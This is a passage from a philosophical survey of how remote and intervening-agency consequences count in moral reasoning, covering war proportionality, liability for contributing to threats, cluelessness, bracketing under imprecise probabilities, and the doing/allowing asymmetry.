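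McMahan raises a different problem, in which an evil man can kill millions by pressing a button and will do so whenever anyone opposes him. If those deaths count in full, he can make it wrong to resist him. McMahan notes that discounting them would only weaken the blackmail, because half of several million deaths is still far too many. He is prepared to accept that wicked people can have this power over decent ones. Resisting may still be worth it if it deters later blackmailers.

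Bazargan thinks the middle position is closest to common sense. A side effect already counts for less than an intended harm, and on this position an enabled side effect counts for even less, because someone else chose to cause it. He attributes the position to Hurka, who is more cautious. Hurka rejects leaving enabled harms out, but he allows that counting them in full may be correct and leaves the matter unresolved. He doubts that the deaths of suicide bombers should count in full against the side that provoked them. Bazargan replies that people who choose their own deaths count for less in any case, so Hurka's doubt doesn't show that the bombers' victims should count for less too.

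Hurka also considers discounting harm only in certain cases. One is where the person harmed made the choice himself, as a suicide bomber does. The other is where someone's choice changes how much harm our act does without starting a new process. For example, coalition bombing in the 1991 Gulf War damaged Iraq's water-filtration plants, and more people died because the Iraqi government was slow to repair them. A Soviet nuclear attack in 1968 would have been a new process. The insurgents' murders in Bazargan's example are also a new process, so this rule would count them in full.

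### An occupier's duty to protect

Bazargan is generally sympathetic to a discount, but he argues that an occupying army loses it. He compares the army to a police force that cannot catch a serial killer. The police have captured the killer's former associate, who has murdered fewer people and hates him. If they arm her and let her go, she will very probably kill him and then keep killing, though less often than he would have. Bazargan thinks it would be wrong for the police to do this, even though it would save lives, because they have a special duty to prevent such crimes. For someone with that duty, he argues, enabling a murder is as bad as killing the same person as a side effect.

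An occupying army is the effective government of the territory, whether or not it has any right to be there, so it too has a duty to protect the people. The superpower must then count the insurgents' killings in full, though they still weigh less in its calculation than in the insurgents' own, because the insurgents intend the deaths and the superpower doesn't. With the invented figures, the war has to save 28,000 people to pass the test, and it saves fewer.

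He answers three objections. Soldiers are not trained as police officers, but this only limits what they must do, and armed patrols can still stop the worst assaults. An occupier may have no legitimate authority, but if that weakened its duty, a tyrant could use his own illegitimacy as an excuse for neglecting his people. An army may be doing all it can to stop the killing, but it helped to create the situation, and it could withdraw. Still, the occupation is not wrong in every case, because preventing a much greater evil can justify failing in the duty.

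The police example is weaker than it looks, because the police would be releasing a murderer on purpose and using her to kill someone, while the occupiers want nothing from the insurgents. Bazargan also accepts an awkward consequence of his position. If the superpower only bombed the dictatorship from the air, it would not govern any territory, so the murders that followed the collapse of the local police would count for less. The same murder would then weigh less against a state that bombed a country and stayed away than against one that sent soldiers and failed to keep order, so a state that cared only about passing the test would have a reason to stay away.

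### Benefits that come through a war's aim

Hurka thinks that almost any kind of harm counts against a war, including damage to the economy or to science, but that only some benefits count in favor of it. Lifting the world out of a recession would be good, but it couldn't make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. The main benefits that count are those of achieving the just cause, such as reversing an invasion. Once a state has a just cause, disarming the aggressor, deterring others and ending lesser oppression count as well, though none of them would justify a war alone. For example, most people would think that the Taliban's treatment of women was not enough to justify invading Afghanistan, but that it added to the case for war once the Taliban had sheltered terrorists.

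A benefit counts just as much when it is remote. If a war really did end all wars, Hurka says, this would count massively in its favour, even though the peace would depend on other people deciding not to fight. Someone who gives full credit for such benefits but discounts harms that other people choose to do will find war easier to justify than someone who treats both alike.

Hurka's later essay *Proportionality and Necessity* adds that a benefit doesn't count if it comes only from the means of fighting, as when military spending ends a recession. Suppose that in 1990 Saddam Hussein had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil. Ending the occupations would have brought the price down, and Hurka thinks this economic benefit would count because it would have followed from achieving the war's aim.

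Hurka applies the same test to peace between Israel and the Palestinians. For a while, the Gulf War seemed to have helped, because the contacts made in building a coalition against Iraq contributed to the Oslo Accords. Building the coalition was a means of expelling Iraq from Kuwait, so he thinks the peace was not a relevant benefit. But suppose the 2003 war had ended Iraq's payments to the families of suicide bombers, and this had led to a settlement. Ending support for terrorism is a legitimate aim, so the settlement would have counted as a relevant benefit. The peace would have been the same number of steps from the war in both cases, and would have depended just as much on what Israelis and Palestinians chose to do.

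*Proportionality in the Morality of War* suggests another explanation of the oil example: the harm came from an unjust invasion, and the war would have put it right. The explanations differ if a liberated Kuwait later discovers a new medicine, which follows from achieving the aim but doesn't correct any wrong. Most people would probably not count the medicine as a reason for the war, which suggests that the earlier explanation is better. Hurka accepts that the route is not enough by itself, since the pleasure citizens take in a victory follows from achieving the aim but doesn't count. Some limit on benefits does seem necessary, since, as McMahan notes in *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), anything an unjust aggressor gains from winning cannot offset what the victims suffer.

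### Weapons that someone else would sell

MacAskill and Mogensen test the importance of later choices with a case they call Arms Trader. A brutal dictatorship wants to buy many weapons from a dealer, who foresees that the regime will use them to oppress and murder civilians. He also knows that if he refuses, a less scrupulous competitor will make the sale. MacAskill and Mogensen think that he should refuse, because doing harm is worse than allowing it and he is an active party to the killings only if he sells. This explanation assumes that someone can do harm through another person's free choices, so they use the case against Quinn's and Woollard's suggestions.

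These deaths are not enabled harms, because the regime would kill the same people anyway. Even someone who counts enabled harms in full would find no extra deaths to charge to the dealer, and a consequentialist would find no difference except in who makes the profit. Real cases are less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weapons will kill 1,000 people and that there is a 90% chance of a competitor selling them. The dealer's sale then has an expected cost of

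0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives.

An extra seller might also lower the price, so the regime could buy more weapons. But many people would still object to the sale even if the dealer were certain it made no difference.

The legal philosopher John Gardner describes a part of morality that might explain this. It requires people not to be implicated in wrongdoing, even when the wrongs will happen anyway. If this is why the dealer should refuse, his wrong is joining the regime's project, and the case doesn't show that the regime's killings are harms that he does. This idea also explains why the dealer seems worse than the mugger's victim, who wants no part in what the mugger does next. Dennis Baker similarly distinguished people who assist or encourage a crime from a man who begs quietly.

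### Civilians who contribute to a threat

Some philosophers appeal to intervening agency to explain why armies may not kill civilians who support an unjust war. A munitions worker contributes to the killing, but soldiers decide to fire the shells. The question is whether she is liable to defensive killing, meaning that she has lost her right not to be killed in order to stop a threat. Whether she acted permissibly is a separate question, but both depend partly on how far she must answer for what the soldiers do.

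Kelly, in *The Dissipation of Liability*, quotes David Rodin's example of a cutler who made the knife that an attacker is using. Rodin says that most people wouldn't think the cutler liable to be killed, even if killing him were the only way to stop the attack. He concludes that victims should normally direct force at the person whose action is closest to the threat, with exceptions for groups that share an intention to do harm, such as a military chain of command. Helen Frowe replies with the case of a government minister whose fraud leads to cuts in the prison system that he knows will endanger the public. A prisoner released because of the cuts tries to kill someone, and the victim can save himself by killing either the prisoner or the minister. If only closeness mattered, the victim would have to spare the minister, however guilty the minister was.

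Adam Hosein defends a weaker principle, on which each later choice reduces the responsibility of the people who acted before it. After enough such choices, someone who contributed to a threat is no longer responsible enough to be liable to be killed. Hosein thinks the quality of the choice matters too. If a Nazi officer forces a mayor to shoot a citizen by threatening to kill more people, the mayor's choice is barely free, and the officer remains almost fully responsible.

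Frowe answers with a case in which ten people find a small fire dying out in a house and decide to build it up, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. In one version, they form a line and pass logs along it, and only the last person throws them on the fire. In the other, they stand in a circle and each throws logs on the fire. Hosein's principle implies that the person at the far end of the line is less responsible than the one beside the fire, while everyone in the circle is equally responsible. Frowe finds it implausible that the owner's right to defend herself should depend on where the ten people choose to stand, and this seems right.

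A defender of intervening agency could reply that the ten are acting together, which was also an exception to Hart and Honoré's rule. To answer this, Frowe imagines a man who plans to tell the Nazi authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman. He would take no part in the raid, and clerks, officers and guards would all make choices before she died. Frowe still thinks the woman may kill him if that is the only way to stop him. The case shows that a long series of free choices need not protect the person who started it.

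Kelly tries to defend civilian immunity by arguing that when soldiers put on a uniform, they agree to bear the liability for everyone on their side. Frowe had already objected that people who pose an unjust threat can't decide among themselves whom their victims may kill. Her objection seems right, because the victims never accepted the arrangement.

Frowe explains the cutler's case by what the cutler could foresee. Someone who makes kitchen knives doesn't know that one of them will be used in a murder, while a munitions worker knows what shells are for. Frowe also points out that each extra choice can make the harm more likely, though people often assume it makes the harm less likely. Four relay runners, for example, may get a baton to the finish when one runner would have given up.

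## The view that effects beyond our knowledge may be set aside

Frowe excuses the cutler because he doesn't know that a murderer will use one of his knives. James Lenman thinks that ignorance excuses much more. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) he argues that we know almost nothing about most of the consequences of our acts, and that consequentialists therefore can't tell right from wrong. He thinks we should ordinarily leave out effects we have no way of knowing about. Smart had hoped that remote effects fade or cancel out, so that leaving them out would make little difference, but Lenman would leave them out even if they are enormous.

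### A short drive

Lenman's argument starts from how easily an act changes who is born. Someone driving to buy milk holds up a few other drivers for several seconds. Those drivers get home slightly later and do everything else that evening at slightly different times. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day. As MacAskill and Mogensen explain, about 200 million sperm could fertilise the egg, so even a tiny delay will probably change which one does, and the couple will have a different child. Philosophers call such an act identity-affecting because it changes which people later exist.

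MacAskill and Mogensen allow that some drives to the supermarket change nobody's identity. They assume that people have one child each on average, and a life of 77 years lasts about 28,000 days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drive slightly alters the timing of 100 people's days for a year. That makes 36,500 days, and the expected number of conceptions among them is

36,500 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 1.3.

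Everything the new child does then depends on the drive. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every thousand kill somebody. The expected number of fatal accidents for one more motorist is therefore about

3.5 × 0.003 ≈ 0.01,

or one for every hundred extra motorists. The child who would otherwise have been born might also have grown up to kill someone on the road, so the drive may save a life instead. The new child will delay other people in turn and change which children they have, so the number of people who owe their existence to a carton of milk grows with each generation.

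Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, uses this growth to reject both of Smart's hopes. Her example is someone who helps an old lady across the road. The effects don't fade, because what a person does in a whole lifetime usually matters more than one safe crossing, and the act changes the identity of more and more people over time. She also denies that the good and bad effects will cancel out. If each later effect is independent and equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, the average distance of the total from zero after n effects is about √(2n/π), which is 8 after 100 effects and 80 after 10,000. Most of the good effects offset bad ones, but the remainder keeps growing and soon exceeds the benefit to the old lady. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that the world will go better if they help her.

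### Lenman's argument against consequentialism

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* set out the argument in numbered steps. In a shortened form, they are:

1. Many acts, including most of the morally important ones, have enormous consequences that nobody can trace, because they change who is born.
2. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
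3. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever know whether we are acting rightly.
4. By starting the Holocaust, Hitler changed who was born on a vast scale.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly know whether he acted wrongly.
6. We do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares this argument to scepticism about the external world. People who believe the world exists independently of our minds don't give up that belief just because they can't refute the sceptic, and Dorsey thinks consequentialists are no worse off. The comparison may help someone who wants to know whether consequentialism is true, but not someone who wants to use it to decide what to do.

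MIT OpenCourseWare's notes suggest another reply, that the causal chain ends at another person's free choice or a coincidence, as in the steak-knives case. The driver then causes none of the later deaths, and the argument fails. But our reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it, so the notes add that this reply may depart too far from the spirit of the theory.

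One could also impose a time limit. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hajek considers rescuing consequentialism by counting only short-term consequences, described not too specifically. But this would exclude later harms that are easy to predict, such as a leak that engineers know will start in a toxic waste store in 200 years.

### The button

Lenman's own test is whether a person could foresee an effect. MacAskill and Mogensen quote him as saying that, when even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee certain effects, "the agent should ordinarily simply not regard them as of moral concern". He thinks this view suits non-consequentialists, who care more about living virtuously and treating other people with respect than about promoting good results in the distant future.

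MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" could mean. It can't mean that the agent could have known the effect would happen, because then a person could take any risk with other people's lives as long as the harm wasn't certain. It might mean that the effect was likely enough, but they doubt that any single cut-off will work. They imagine a button that gives you a modest benefit and has a small chance of killing one person. Suppose, with invented figures, that we may ignore any effect with a chance below 1 in 10,000, and that the chance of the death is 1 in 10,001. Now suppose you learn that the button would kill a million people instead, with the same probability. You may still press it under this rule, although the expected number of deaths has risen from about 0.0001 to about 100.

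They conclude that the larger the harm, the smaller the chance we may ignore. But a rule that depends on both the probability and the size of the harm is a way of weighing remote effects, so it no longer gives us a reason to leave them out.

Lenman can avoid the button case by pointing to a difference in evidence. You know that pressing the button might kill a million people and that leaving it alone won't, whereas the driver has no evidence that someone is more likely to die in 50 years if he goes out for milk than if he stays at home. So we could set aside an effect when nothing we know connects it with one option rather than the other. Greaves draws her line in nearly this way. When she asks what a person should expect, she counts an effect as foreseeable if one act clearly makes it more likely than another does, even if it remains extremely unlikely. She adds that foreseeable effects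 need not be direct, or near in time or space.

### Effects that could go either way

Greaves uses this idea to defend judging acts by their expected consequences. Suppose that the birth of a murderous dictator in the 22nd century would make the world worse by 1,000,000 units. Let q be the probability that helping the old lady would lead to this dictator while walking past would not, and let r be the probability of the reverse. The dictator then contributes

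1,000,000 × (r − q)

to the expected value of helping her. We can invent a story in which helping leads to the dictator, but an exactly matching story has walking past lead to him, and it is just as plausible. So q equals r, and the contribution is zero however terrible the dictator would be. The same goes for every other effect of this kind, which leaves the benefit to the old lady to settle the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks that it's no threat to consequentialism.

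Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, according to which we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle gives contradictory answers when we can divide the possibilities in different ways. Greaves illustrates this with a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. The chance that its cover is red is 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if they are, say, ten colours.

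Greaves replies that the contradictions rule out an unrestricted principle but not every use of it. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, you should surely think heads as likely as tails. Medical researchers also need a neutral starting assumption before they can calculate from a trial the probability that a drug works. She admits that nobody has yet said exactly when the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly applies to the old lady. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

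Lenman suggests that the foreseeable consequences are a mere drop in the ocean, but MIT OpenCourseWare's notes point out that a human life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. If the unknown effects favour neither act, then saving someone's life is as good a reason to act as it would be without them.

In simple cases, Greaves and Lenman agree that the driver may set the unknown effects aside, but for different reasons. Lenman thinks that such effects are ordinarily not the driver's moral concern. Greaves thinks that they matter fully but that their expected value is zero, so on her view the driver must take account of anything he learns that changes that value. She also notes that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so cluelessness isn't a problem only for consequentialists. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that it is a worse problem for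 people who accept a strict rule against harming.

Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, offers a statistical reply to Lenman. Nobody can predict one roll of a die, but anyone can predict roughly how 6,000 rolls will come out. Similarly, we may have good reason to believe that a pattern of action tends to have better consequences even though we can't predict the results of a single act. Suppose, with invented figures, that a helpful act gains 1 unit on average, and that unforeseeable effects have a standard deviation of 1,000. One such act has almost an even chance of doing harm overall. Over four million acts, the expected gain is 4 million, while the standard deviation, if the effects are independent, is only

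1,000 × √4,000,000 = 2 million.

The pattern as a whole then does good about 98% of the time.

The reply assumes that we can treat the effects as if they came from a probability distribution. Burch-Brown suggests that this may be reasonable when many small, independent influences cancel out, as they do with dice and the climate, but accepts that it is hard to say exactly when this happens. The reply also assumes that the average gain is positive. Doctors can estimate the near-term effects of a treatment from their records, but nobody has records of what helping people leads to over a thousand years. If a practice had systematically bad long-run effects, repeating it would make the harm more certain.

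### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks there are harder cases, where we have some reasons to think that one act's remote effects tend to be better and other reasons to think that the alternative's do, and it's unclear how to weigh these reasons. She calls this complex cluelessness.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated mosquito nets. Organisations that compare charities rank it near the top, mostly by counting the deaths it prevents among children under five. A child who survives might live for another 60 years, which adds one person to the population for that time, and the population may grow further when the child has children. But parents may have fewer children when they expect more of them to survive. If the population does grow, there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad, and the total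 effect could be larger than the benefit to the child. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services may make governments less inclined to provide good services and citizens less likely to demand them.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the argument that the world has too many people isn't a mirror image of the argument that it has too few. By contrast, every story about how helping the old lady leads to a dictator has an exact counterpart about walking past her. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

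She says that some people give little or nothing to charity because of this kind of doubt. But she points out that decisions about going to war, raising taxes, having children and giving up caffeine have the same structure, and we would think something was wrong with a person who could never make such decisions. She leaves open whether the doubts about charity are excessive too, or whether she hasn't yet identified what makes those cases so uncomfortable.

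Some people would count the unknown effects as zero. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that our evidence about the future is too poor to show that any act is better overall than any other. In the discussion of *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026), which offered prizes for replies to DiGiovanni, a commenter called Arepo argued that we should use our best estimates for effects we can assess and give the rest an expected value of zero. DiGiovanni replied that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall doesn't make the two possibilities exactly balance. Arepo answered that zero is reasonable until someone learns something relevant, at which point they should update their estimate.

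Arepo's policy works well in the case of the old lady. It is less convincing for the population effect, because demographers and economists know a good deal about it. Someone who puts that effect at zero is making a judgement about the evidence, and has no more support for zero than for a small positive or negative figure.

### Malaria nets or a wish

Many philosophers describe this kind of ignorance with an imprecise probability, a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can give to the Against Malaria Foundation and save a child's life, or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving the child may also change the chance that the world runs out of resources.

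| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | The future, if resources run out | The future, if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

Suppose that the chance of resources running out is 0.3 if the donor pays for the wish, and somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8 if she pays for nets. These figures are adapted from those of Kollin and colleagues, whose own range of 0.3 to 0.8 would never let nets be better for the future. The expected values are

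wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
nets, if the chance is 0.1: 10 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 50 = 45
nets, if the chance is 0.8: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60.

Nets are better if the chance is below 0.36 and worse if it is above. The donor can't tell from the evidence whether the chance is above or below 0.36, so she can't say which donation is better overall.

Whether she may choose either donation depends on the rule for acting on a range of probabilities, and Greaves compares three. On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so both donations are permissible. On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better at any of those probabilities, so both are wrong. On a third view, there is no fact of the matter about whether either is permissible. Greaves thinks that this view, if any, explains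 why such choices are so uncomfortable. The other two give both donations the same status, so the donor could pick one as casually as she would pick between two equally good options.

Kollin and colleagues use the liberal rule for ordinary consequentialism, so that theory permits the donor to fund the wish. Most people think she should save the child's life. Kollin and colleagues try to explain this judgment without giving up impartiality, using a method they call bracketing. The donor bases her choice on the effects she can compare and sets aside those she can't. The two children together get 10 from nets and 1 from the wish, and she can't compare the effects on the future, so under bracketing she should give to the Against Malaria Foundation.

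Giving less weight to later effects might lead to the same answer, though Smart thought this habit parochial. But Kollin and colleagues point out that we may know less about an earlier effect than about a later one, so a discount for time would sometimes give less weight to the effect we know more about.

### When the two kinds of bracketing disagree

There are two ways to bracket. Bottom-up bracketing takes people one at a time, sets aside anyone for whom it's unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. Top-down bracketing compares the options' combined effects on groups of people, using each group that can be compared but that nobody else could join without making the comparison unclear. An option wins if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. If one option is better for some groups and worse for others, the method doesn't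 rank the two.

Both methods favour nets in the donor's case, but they can conflict. Suppose a river is about to flood either its east or its west bank, and nobody has any idea which. Two rescue plans would affect Anna, Ben and Cara differently. The story is invented, but the figures come from Kollin and colleagues.

| | Anna | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, east bank floods | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
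| Plan A, west bank floods | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Plan B, east bank floods | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan B, west bank floods | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that the east bank floods, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Ben's expected benefit is 10p from plan A and 20(1 − p) from plan B, so plan A is better for him only if p is above 2/3. Plan A is better for Cara only if p is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing sets Ben and Cara aside, leaving only Anna, so it selects plan A. Top-down bracketing starts with all three people together and selects plan B, because their total benefit is 20 under plan B and 11 under plan A whichever bank floods.

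Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method because they think it can't be right to choose a plan that produces less good whatever happens. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the competition, defends the bottom-up method. On this view, our reasons to do good come from individual people. Anna can object to plan B because it is definitely worse for her. Neither Ben nor Cara can object to plan A, since for all anyone knows it is the better plan for them.

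Impartial Partially supports this with Kagan's example of an infinite line of people, where there is one person at every whole-number level of welfare. If everyone moves up by 100, they are all better off, but there is still exactly one person at every level. We would miss the improvement if we looked only at the list of levels and not at how each person fared.

The infinite line shows that it can matter who gets what, but it doesn't justify ignoring Ben and Cara. Whoever chooses plan A knows that one of them will lose 20 and the other will gain only 10. Nobody knows which one will lose, but that isn't a reason to treat the loss as if it might not happen.

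Top-down bracketing also has an odd result. Suppose that Dan, too, gets 1 from plan A and nothing from plan B. An office responsible for Anna and Ben has to set Ben aside, so it chooses plan A. An office responsible for Cara and Dan has to set Cara aside, so it also chooses plan A. But a head office responsible for all four compares totals of 12 and 20 and chooses plan B. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because Ben and Cara together provide a strong reason for plan B that neither provides alone.

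### Rankings that go in a circle

Both methods can also rank three options in a circle. In this example from Kollin and colleagues, the first person's result is certain, while the second person's depends on an event whose probability we know nothing about.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the event happens | Second person, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| b | 1 | 20 | 2 |
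| c | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between a and b, either could turn out better for the second person, so we set that person's result aside and choose a for the first person's sake. We choose b over c for the same reason. But we choose c over a, because c is better for the second person by at least 8 whatever happens, and the first person loses only 2. Each option therefore loses to one of the others.

Philosophers worry that a person with such a ranking would give up value for nothing. Suppose he has option a, and someone offers to swap it for a slightly worse version of a. If he refuses, he can swap a for b, and if he refuses again, he can swap it for c. He reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take c. The second offer is therefore a choice between b and c, and he would take b. The first offer is then a choice between the worse version of a and b, and he takes the worse version of a.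 He could have kept a by refusing every offer.

Kollin and colleagues reply that he should first discard any plan that is worse when he counts everybody. Since option c is better overall than a at every probability, he discards the plan of keeping a, and the worse version of a with it. Bracketing then favours b over c, so he never ends up with the worse version of a. They aren't sure that this is the best way to handle a series of choices, partly because it may go wrong when someone could pause to gather information that would change what he brackets.

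This reply stops him from being exploited, but the circle still affects which acts are permissible. If only a and b are available, he must choose a. If c is also available, the rule Kollin and colleagues adopt for choosing among three or more options lets him choose any of the three. So adding c makes b permissible, even if he doesn't choose c.

### Whose effects to bracket

DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, had raised a more basic doubt, which *Impartial Partially* quotes. A donor might say that nets save lives and that she is clueless about everything else, but she could equally say that nets slightly lower the chance of a future with an astronomical number of happy people and that she is clueless about the rest. If she may divide up the effects as she likes, she can get whichever answer she wants.

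Impartial Partially answers that the natural way to divide effects is by the person they affect. The donor has to consider all of an act's effects on a person, immediate and later, before deciding whether to set that person aside. This prevents her from counting only the convenient effects, but it brings back the problem of identity-affecting acts, because many future people will exist only if she makes a particular choice.

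Jesse Clifton, another co-author, raised this in a comment on the essay. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if the donor chooses nets and will never exist otherwise. If not existing counts as zero for Alice, nets are better for her, so she has to be included in the comparison. But other people will exist only if the donor pays for the wish, and they have to be included on the other side. Nearly every act changes who is born, so there will be vast numbers of people on both sides, and the comparison will probably become unclear again.

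Clifton has suggested dividing up the effects by regions of space and time instead. Some happy person might live in a given region whichever way the donor chooses, and the donor can't tell which choice is better for that region, so she can set it aside. But he admits that regions don't seem to matter morally, whereas people may. Michael St Jules, another commenter, proposed matching each possible person with a counterpart who would exist under the other choice, based on shared causes such as common ancestry. He expects that bottom-up bracketing would rarely guide anyone's choice without some such matching.

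Impartial Partially rejects counterparts and questions whether a person who never exists has any level of welfare, even zero. That would allow the donor to set happy Alice aside. But if Alice's life would be miserable, the paper holds that this is a reason not to bring her into existence. Suppose nets would save Mel from malaria but might also lead to Alice's miserable life. Nobody can say how likely that life is, so it's unclear how Mel's benefit compares with Alice's suffering, and either choice is permissible. Impartial Partially accepts this answer. It may be right for one Mel and one Alice, but real donors face enormous numbers of possible Alices, and the paper doesn't say how often its method would still recommend nets.

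Even where bracketing gives an answer, it is unclear how much weight the answer has. DiGiovanni doubted that saving a life is as urgent when we bracket the other effects as it would be if they really balanced out, since we still care about the effects we set aside. Impartial Partially compares this with a case where saving someone has exactly a one-half chance of leading to a vast benefit and a one-half chance of leading to an equally vast harm. In that case, we would still think it urgent to save the person.

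Brian Hedden, a philosopher whose objection both works discuss, would say that the cases differ because a small benefit to somebody else can decide between two options that are exactly equal for one person, but not when it's unclear which is better for that person. Kollin and colleagues answer that his objection assumes a particular way of weighing reasons, which defenders of bracketing reject. That seems a fair defence, but it leaves bracketing supported mainly by the intuition that the donor should save the child.

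### Comparable effects and direct effects

Kollin and colleagues think that bracketing would usually lead people to focus on the near future, because we generally know less about the distant future. They accept that some events, such as human extinction, would have lasting effects that we can evaluate, but they argue that we can't reliably tell which acts make those events more or less likely. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and so make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone make a biological weapon.

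Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, by contrast, don't think that any reasonable range of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for acting on the distant future. On their view, fewer effects would be bracketed, and efforts to prevent extinction might count for a great deal. Bracketing can't settle whether they are right, because which effects it sets aside depends on how wide the ranges should be.

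Bracketing doesn't support the view that only direct effects matter, in any of the five senses of "direct". An effect that is many steps away, depends on other people's choices and falls on strangers still counts if we can tell which act makes it better. A direct effect may have to be set aside because we can't tell this. Suppose a man finds a hiker unconscious from a snakebite, beside an unlabelled bottle that might contain the antidote or a poison. The effect on the hiker would be immediate, but the man may be unable to tell whether giving the contents would be better or worse for the hiker than giving nothing.

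Foreseeability is the closest of the five senses, but it isn't the same either. The donor can foresee that saving children will affect the size of the population, but she can't tell whether this is good or bad overall.

Changing one figure in her choice shows the difference. Suppose new research narrows the chance of resources running out, if she gives to the Against Malaria Foundation, from between 0.1 and 0.8 to between 0.4 and 0.8. The expected value of nets now lies between −60 and 0, while the wish is still worth 6. Someone who counts only the direct effects on the two children will still favor nets by 10 to 1. Under both kinds of bracketing, she should now fund the wish, because she can compare the effects on the future and they outweigh the child's life. She could learn this only by first looking into the remote effects.

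## Whether a strict rule against harming survives remote effects

Greaves argues that a driver can ignore the unknown effects of going out for milk because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. But they cancel only if causing a death matters exactly as much as preventing one, and many non-consequentialists deny this. They accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than those against allowing the same harm. On this view, pushing someone into a lake where he drowns is worse than failing to pull him out.

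Philippa Foot described a rescuer driving along a narrow path to save five people from the tide. He can reach them in time only by driving over a woman on the path. Most people think he must stop. MacAskill and Mogensen agree with Kagan that the doctrine of doing and allowing harm can't fully explain this, because driving on would also actively save five people. Non-consequentialists therefore need a second principle, that the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good.

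### Dice, medicine and a carton of milk

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people who hold these principles should do as little as possible. They begin by imagining a sealed box containing two enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar. If the total is below the average, somebody's life will be saved. Otherwise, somebody will be killed. They think a non-consequentialist must refuse to shake the box, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing someone.

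As described, the case is a poor test because a total equal to the average counts as a killing. With two ordinary dice the average is 7, so the chance of killing someone is 21 in 36 and the chance of saving someone is 15 in 36. A consequentialist would therefore refuse to roll too. Having nothing happen when the total is exactly average would fix this. A bigger difference from ordinary life is that nobody dies if the dice stay in the box, whereas people will die on the roads whether or not the driver goes out for milk.

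So the argument has to compare deaths the driver would cause with deaths he would allow. His trip changes who is born, and so who later kills and who later saves. He has no reason to expect more deaths from going out than from staying at home, but if he goes out he will have caused the deaths that follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that killing a person counts as −10, letting a person die counts as −1, and a rescue counts as 1, whether he brings it about or allows it. If one unforeseeable death and one unforeseeable rescue will follow either choice, the totals are

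going out: −10 + 1 = −9
staying at home: −1 + 1 = 0.

The milk isn't worth 9, so the errand to get it fails the test. Over time the deaths and rescues may run into the thousands or even millions, and MacAskill and Mogensen therefore think more important errands will fail too.

The sum depends on giving a rescue the same value whether the driver brings it about or allows it. Suppose instead that doing good is better than allowing it by as much as doing harm is worse than allowing it. A rescue he brings about would then count as 10, the total for going out would be −10 + 10 = 0, and it would be permissible for him to go out for milk.

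MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with a case they call Medicine. You have the only vial of a drug and could use it to save one person. Somebody else could use it to save five people you can't reach. If doing good had the extra value, saving the one yourself would count as 10 and letting the five be saved as 5, so you should keep the vial, which is plainly wrong. The case leaves room for a small bonus for doing good oneself, but that wouldn't be enough to justify the driver's going out. If a rescue he brings about counts as 2, going out still comes to −8.

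They mention the Jain ideal of sitting motionless until one starves so as to harm no living thing, but they don't recommend doing nothing. They consider that conclusion absurd, and count its absurdity against the principles that lead to it.

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, had made a similar argument from chaos theory, the idea that tiny changes can have dramatic results. He imagines a hermit who only tends a garden. Over a lifetime, the hermit's movements will probably kill some number of people, N, and save about as many others. If we count the hermit's own survival, staying alive saves N + 1 people and kills N. But we may not take one person's organs to save two, even if we are one of the two, so the hermit is not permitted to go on living. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is a distraction and rely on the timing of conceptions instead.

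### How many days it takes

In a footnote to their 2019 working paper, they estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects 700,000 days of other people's lives. They assume that each person produces one child on average. A life lasts about 28,000 days, so on that assumption the expected number of altered conceptions is

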